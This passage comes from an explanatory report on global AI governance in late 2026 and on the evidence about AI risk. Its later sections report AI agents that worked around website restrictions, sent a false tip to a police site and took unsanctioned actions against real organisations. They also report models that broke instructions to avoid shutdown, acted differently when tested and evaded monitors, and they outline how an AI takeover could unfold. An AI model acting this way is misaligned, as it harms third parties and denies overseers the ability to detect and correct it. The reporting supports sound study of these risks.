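Asked what people should take away from the summit, Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This is stricter than his position on 16 September, when he spoke of slowing down if the risks became too great. Under the new rule, a developer that could not yet control a model would have to wait, even if nothing had gone wrong. The rule might require a slowdown now, since OpenAI's chief scientist has doubts about alignment. But Guterres did not list a limit on the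 speed of development among the parts of his framework.

### The Security Council debate of 24 November

The next day Guterres took the proposal to a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He again asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight. He demanded more pointedly than in September that AI companies answer for what they build. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, according to Xinhua.

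Guterres described three ways in which unregulated AI threatens peace. First, armed forces and armed groups were using it to choose targets, and he called its possible integration into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". Second, it spread falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate. Third, it had set off an uncontrolled commercial and geopolitical race, which he illustrated with disputes over minerals, energy and water rather than companies cutting their safety tests. He did not include loss of control, the fear behind Amodei's call for a slowdown, among the three.

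He also asked states to urgently start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The week before, around 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully for such negotiations in Geneva, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up a large majority.

The Council had meanwhile set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which met for the first time on 18 November. It gives members a regular place to discuss AI, but it cannot take decisions for the Council.

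### What each part would require

A common baseline is a minimum standard that every frontier developer has to meet, wherever it works. States would have to decide which systems it covers, what those systems must not do, and what happens when one falls short. Even deciding which systems to cover is difficult, because a threshold based on computing power would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, while one based on abilities needs tests that all the governments trust. A usable baseline might require developers to keep a new model off the internet until outside testers have confirmed that it doesn't attack other computers while doing an ordinary task, but Guterres hasn't proposed anything that specific.

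Common methods of evaluation matter because two laboratories can get very different results from the same model. One might test it for an hour without tools, while the other tests it for a week with far more computing power and finds that it can break into a bank's computers. Governments would have to agree on the tasks, the time, the tools and the scoring. Common methods are probably the easiest part of the framework to accept, since a country can use the same test as its rivals without promising to limit anything.

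Guterres also wanted every country to be able to test AI under local conditions. In a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel said that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might grant it in another language, and testing only in English would not reveal this.

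The transparency requirements would cover serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A near miss could be a model that tried to leave its test environment but was blocked by a safeguard. Airlines learn a lot from such reports, partly because pilots can often file them without being punished. AI companies have less reason to be frank if regulators or courts can use their reports against them. States would therefore have to decide how much to protect companies that report their own failures, and too much protection would undermine the accountability Guterres also wants.

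Independent oversight is the most demanding part. The overseers would need access to unreleased models, and the companies must not be able to dismiss them. The Scientific Panel has no such powers, and the UN could hardly afford a new inspectorate.

Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as examples of accountability, saying they had earned trust because governments held "their makers to account". National regulators are mainly responsible for this in aviation and medicine. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, for example, but national authorities certify the aircraft. The nuclear example fits less well, because international liability treaties generally make the plant's operator pay for an accident, not the company that built the reactor. An equivalent rule for AI could leave a hospital liable for a model's mistakes while the model's developer paid nothing.

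### Which UN body could adopt it

The General Assembly is the most likely place for the framework to be adopted. It could pass the whole framework as a resolution without risking a veto, though each government would still have to write the baselines into its own law.

The UN calendar suits this route fairly well. Participants in the second Global Dialogue could prepare a text in May 2027, and the Assembly could consider it in the session that opens that September, two months before Guterres's deadline. The Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact in that session and could use the review to give the Panel new tasks, such as collecting incident reports. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that already issues voluntary technical standards, could work on common tests.

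Only the Security Council could make the framework binding on every state at once, and any of its five permanent members could veto that.

States could also negotiate a treaty, either among themselves or through the Assembly. Negotiators finished the treaty banning nuclear weapons within a few months in 2017, and 122 states voted for the text, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A majority of states could write an AI treaty just as quickly without the United States and China, but it would not bind the countries with the leading AI companies.

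### Responses from China, the United States and small states

China came closer than the United States to supporting the idea. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council on 24 November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese report adds that he wanted a governance framework and standards with broad consensus and that he said AI must always remain under human control.

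This falls short of accepting Guterres's proposal. Fu does not endorse the one-year deadline or independent oversight in either report, and "broad consensus" leaves China free to object to any particular text. He also opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, an objection China could make to foreign inspectors in its AI laboratories. Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls.

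None of these reports on the two meetings includes an American reply, but the US position was already clear because Trump had again opposed global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit a few days before Bridgetown. The Express Tribune, carrying an AFP story, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete for the lead. That judgment is fair for binding rules but less so for shared tests and incident reports, since Washington and Beijing had already agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

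Small states had different priorities. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

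Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further. She agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale.

The switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought started to malfunction. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from abroad, or work on open models that people had already downloaded. The bank could also have trouble collecting compensation. A Barbadian court might order a Californian company to pay, but if the company had no assets in Barbados, the bank would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the order.

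### The Paris Call

France had already produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Either more governments had joined by then or he was counting differently.

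The Paris Call's signatories promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. These promises overlap with two parts of Guterres's framework, and they have the advantage that some of the leading companies have accepted them. But the testing promise is much weaker if companies can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The text also sets no deadlines, so a company could sign, test one model in 2028 and say it had kept its promise. Nor does it set a common limit on risk. A safety group told The Next Web that the text lacked teeth because of these two omissions.

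Macron did suggest that countries enforce it by letting AI companies into their markets only if the companies agree to the Paris Call's principles. Mottley's conditions of sale rest on the same idea, that buyers of AI can set terms even where they have no power over how companies develop it. A company could easily give up its business in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would think hard before leaving the much larger European Union market. But France could not impose such a condition on the whole EU by itself, and the Trump administration would probably treat it as a trade barrier against American companies.

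### The White House accord

Trump had also started asking AI companies for promises. On 29 September, eight days after he again called the fear of AI a hoax, he signed a voluntary AI safety accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

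The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against unintended access to computer systems. OpenAI's models had gained such access when they attacked Hugging Face in July. By signing, Trump agreed to precautions against a small version of the danger he had dismissed.

This was a change from Trump's statement two weeks earlier that a strong and smart president was the only control AI needed, but his position on slowing AI development stayed the same. He praised the executives for the growth their technology would bring, and the reported steps did not restrict what they could build. Amodei said at the same event that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

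The accord and Guterres's framework both call for independent checks, but they differ mainly in who can act on the results. Under the accord, an auditor who finds that a company's controls have failed reports to the company's directors, who can ignore the warning. A framework with credible oversight would presumably have the auditor also report to someone outside the company. Google and Meta signed Trump's text but not Macron's, so they do not seem to object to outside checks as such.

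Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the accord is not law that courts enforce. He also said the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have some reason to expose one another, but companies with similar problems may prefer to keep quiet. Trump planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement and said he would name someone to run it.

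### Can the US government regulate and prosecute AI companies?

In September Trump had counted existing law as one of the country's guardrails. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, gives that claim some support. In mid-October the agency confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (October 2026).

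The FTC began this investigation in the summer, before Trump's posts, under its existing powers. Anthropic said the case could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Consumer law may therefore affect frontier AI more than its wording suggests.

It could even make the White House accord partly enforceable. If a company falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a data-privacy agreement with Europe.

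But a subpoena is a demand for evidence, and neither news story reports a charge or a fine. The FTC brings civil cases, so it would have to refer a suspected crime to the Justice Department. The FTC also has little power over a company that is open about a dangerous model and doesn't release it to customers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would fill that gap with a prohibition. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026).

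Reason's headline states the main objection to the bill. A ban meant to stop superintelligence before it exists has to cover earlier systems, and if its list of precursor traits is too broad, it will cover products people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Amodei most, and would not affect existing products. But regulators would have to decide how much AI help to allow in building a new model, when AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs.

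The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause, according to Newsweek's "Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban" (December 2026).

Trump was therefore right that the government can investigate AI companies and punish some kinds of misconduct. Congress could also regulate them much more strictly. But in early December no federal law required a frontier developer to show that it could control its models. The White House accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, so they are not yet law.

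### The search for Guterres's successor

Guterres told AFP he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". His successor had still not been chosen on 5 December. The Security Council was voting on eight candidates, five women and three men, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

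Before the Council votes formally on a recommendation, its members test support in secret straw polls, in which they mark each name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". They held the tenth on 30 November, and Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) attributes the published results to leaks. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these figures:

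| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica), head of the UN's trade agency | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates), diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana), UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but would fail if either of the two permanent members opposing her used its veto. Only one permanent member opposes Nusseibeh, down from three on 20 November, but she is one vote short of the nine she needs. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that most diplomats were now focused on these two candidates, and that the possibility of an empty office in January was becoming more credible every day.

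The UN Charter has no rule for a deadlock in the Council over the next Secretary-General (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). Officials have considered appointing an acting chief or extending Guterres's term (The Straits Times, *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, 2026). Either would probably slow the AI framework, because a caretaker would have little standing to press the United States and China and would have to spend much of the year on wars and budget cuts.

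Guterres said on 5 December that the next Secretary-General must be independent of powerful countries. The selection process makes that difficult, because a candidate who promised to press for limits on frontier AI would risk an American veto.

The candidates' statements about AI are brief and mostly predate the September dispute. In August the Ugandan diplomat Olara Otunnu promised the General Assembly to harness AI's "unprecedented opportunities", and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Neither said in these remarks whether they would take up the framework. Grossi has the most relevant experience, since he runs the nuclear inspectorate that Guterres once singled out as a possible model for AI, but of the four he also faces the most opposition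 from permanent members.

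## What the evidence says about the risk in dispute

By early December 2026 it was clear that people were using AI to break into computers, and that AI systems sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. No experiment had shown that AI could seize power or kill everyone, so arguments about extinction rested on forecasts.

### The Scientific Panel's findings

The broadest review of the evidence was the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The panel's members broadly agreed on the text, though none had to endorse every point. Readers have to judge the panel's confidence in each finding from the wording and from a list of evidence gaps near the end, because the panel did not use graded terms such as the IPCC's "very likely".

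The Panel wrote most firmly about harm to users, much of which has already happened. Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The Panel links this behaviour, called sycophancy, to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Chatbots' role in those deaths is less certain, because the Panel relies partly on allegations in lawsuits. It also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

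The Panel was confident about the risk of AI-assisted hacking and reported that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. AI's hacking skill also helps defenders. With help from AI, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Studies also indicated that AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the Panel listed the size of that risk among the things scientists understand poorly.

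The evidence was least settled on social and economic effects. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. In one laboratory study, a model tuned for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The Panel could not say how such effects on individuals combine to change a society.

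The Panel stated flatly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, models had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some could also tell when researchers were testing them, so a good result may only mean that the model behaved well for the test. The Panel was much less sure about the consequences. It wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate the probability of such outcomes or of extinction.

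The lack of a guarantee is by itself weak evidence that a disaster will happen, since nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either. But aviation regulators know from millions of flights how often airliners fail, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents. The Panel also finished its report before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its findings on control rest largely on laboratory work.

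### Hacking a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models' potential for misuse on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, AISI reported.

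AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and its median cost was $168.

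Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model can beat this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But every run used the same network, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model would do against other companies' networks.

AISI's test conditions also favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At a real company, staff might notice an intruder during those five hours and disconnect the computers it was using. A member of the public would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

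The security firm Irregular asked AI models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, or can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports this. Irregular's result suggests that a "Critical" rating would not mean the model can break into every system.

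The safeguards may not protect people for long. In an earlier comparison of hacking skills, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be available in the first half of 2027, and anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

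Tests of AI's capabilities don't measure how much criminals have used them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate.

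Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but that AI had made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but some do not.

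These attackers were not yet doing what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy. Good basic security would have stopped most of them, and it remains useful however frontier AI develops. But in its response to the Zero Energy result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

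### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence against quick alarm about misuse comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work needed to build a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using a virus not known to cause disease.

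Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers used models without the safety filters that block dangerous biological questions, so refusals probably don't explain the poor result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial found no significant difference, but with so few successes it could not rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it to AI multiplying that rate by more than two and a half. AI users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of those without AI), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated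 that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the models of December 2026. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types, according to its "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5". In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

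The biology trial and the Zero Energy test are compatible because they measured different things. Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helps a beginner who still has to handle cells and pipettes, while AISI measured what a model can do by itself on a computer. AI may become dangerous in hacking well before it does in biology, because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory.

### When AI systems act against instructions

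The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case of partial loss of control, but there were others. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In such tests, researchers ask a model to hack a practice target, so the failure is that it goes beyond that target.

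AISI disclosed a similar failure of its own. While comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, it discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software or services that the intended targets rely on. In simulations that AISI reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier, less capable OpenAI models.

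On 9 October Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

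Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). The website marked the tip as spam, so it seems fair to call the damage "minimal". But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the tip, because a company can't correct an AI system without knowing that something has gone wrong.

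Detection may also be getting harder. Developers have used models' written reasoning to spot bad intentions, but in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models also evaded a monitor that checked only their actions more often than earlier models had.

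### How far these cases are from a takeover

These incidents show that an AI agent will sometimes break a rule to finish a task, and that its developer may not notice for weeks. They don't show that any model was seeking power. An agent that gets around a website's restrictions to complete an assigned task may have no aim beyond that task, but people can still lose control of it, and it can cause harm as a result.

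To take over, an AI would have to keep its access while skilled people tried to remove it, and find enough computing power to keep running after its developer shut it down. It would also have to control electricity, money, weapons or other essentials firmly enough that people could not simply take them back. None of the incidents came close to this. After the escapes at OpenAI, the company could still pause its training and change its safeguards.

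The Zero Energy result makes the risk somewhat more plausible, because a model that can break into well-protected networks might find computing power outside its developer's control. But holding thousands of networks against governments and technology companies that know about the attack would be much harder than breaking into one.

AI that improves itself could shorten the time people have to prepare. In its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with research. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR used Anthropic's internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders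 therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

One doubling in the speed of AI research isn't enough to show whether progress will keep accelerating. If research stays at twice its old speed, ten years of progress at the old rate will take five years. If the speed doubles again every year, the same progress will take only two and a half. METR's comparison can't show which will happen. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), but a month later its chief called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

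### What forecasts of extinction rest on

No experiment can settle whether AI will cause human extinction. It has never happened, so forecasters cannot calculate a rate from past cases the way insurers do for house fires. They have to judge the likelihood of a chain of events instead. In a typical loss-of-control scenario, developers build AI that is much more capable than people, it pursues aims that conflict with human survival, developers fail to correct it in time, it gains enough power that nobody can stop it, and everyone dies.

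Disagreements about each step multiply into much larger disagreements about the result. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 33% chance of extinction. With 50% for each step the result is about 3%, and with 20% it is about 0.03%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the method could understate the total risk because it leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a pathogen that people design with AI.

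Tests of AI's abilities provide some evidence about the first of these steps, and incidents of disobedience are relevant to the next two. There is almost no direct evidence about whether an AI could keep power against organised resistance, or whether such a disaster would leave survivors.

Surveys measure what experts believe, and experts' answers depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents, asked only about cases in which people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers were probably rough guesses.

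People with a record of accurate forecasting have been more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster" put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters earned that title by predicting events months or a few years ahead, so they may be no better than others at predicting events decades away. Both studies predate the incidents of 2026. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is recent, but it is one person's view, and Jacob Coxon cited no survey for his claim about his colleagues.

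### Why researchers disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly an AI's abilities would turn into power over the world. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast those effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

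Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a network, so developers can train the model on thousands of attempts. They have no such quick, clear way to score ruling a country or winning a war. If the gap remains, success in Zero Energy is a poor guide to whether AI could take over.

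A hostile AI wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it, though. Hospitals and government offices that are slow to change may delay AI's economic benefits, but their slowness doesn't protect their computers and may leave old flaws unrepaired for longer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's answer to this danger is society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. On that view, repairing old flaws and preparing for attacks would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

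Others disagree mainly about timing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026). In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil put at about 20% the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts concern AI's capabilities, so someone could accept Patel's dates and still think that developers will keep such systems under control.

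The incidents of 2026 should still raise people's estimates of the risk somewhat, whatever they believed before. Suppose those incidents were three times as likely in a world where developers will eventually lose control of AI for good as in one where they won't. Someone who had given permanent loss of control a 1% chance should raise that to about 3%, and someone who had given it 30% should raise that to about 56%. The factor of three is invented, but the example shows how two reasonable people can learn from the same events and still disagree widely.

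### Judging Trump and Guterres by the same standard

The evidence supports Trump's phrase "things that won't happen" only if it shows that their chance is close to zero. Guterres's phrase "cannot afford to ignore" is easier to support, because the danger only has to be plausible and serious.

Trump's claim is wrong about misuse and limited loss of control. His hoax post covered "all other things bad" as well as AI "taking over the World". Criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks when he wrote it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. He may turn out to be right that AI will never take over or destroy humanity, but the evidence doesn't justify his certainty.

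The evidence supports Guterres's claim about misuse and loss of control, since both have already caused incidents and AI's abilities are growing. The case for extinction risk is weaker because it depends on uncertain forecasts, but it still justifies research and testing, which cost little compared with what is at stake. Few governments would knowingly ignore a danger to everyone, even if its probability were 0.38%, or about 1 in 260.

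Some of his other statements went further than the evidence. He said the world already faced an existential threat from runaway AI, while the Panel found only that catastrophic outcomes were possible. When he presented its report in July, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations). That is true of many harms to users and of AI's growing skill at hacking, but the Panel's list of evidence gaps includes biological misuse, effects on jobs and whether existing rules work.

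The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may not have good evidence of a danger until it is too late to act on it. This is especially true of a takeover, since the only conclusive proof would be the takeover itself. But the same reasoning could justify precautions against almost any imaginable disaster, so governments still need some evidence that a danger is plausible. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that loss of control is plausible. They justify better monitoring and outside testing more clearly than a long slowdown, which would also delay AI's benefits and might fail if rivals didn't join.
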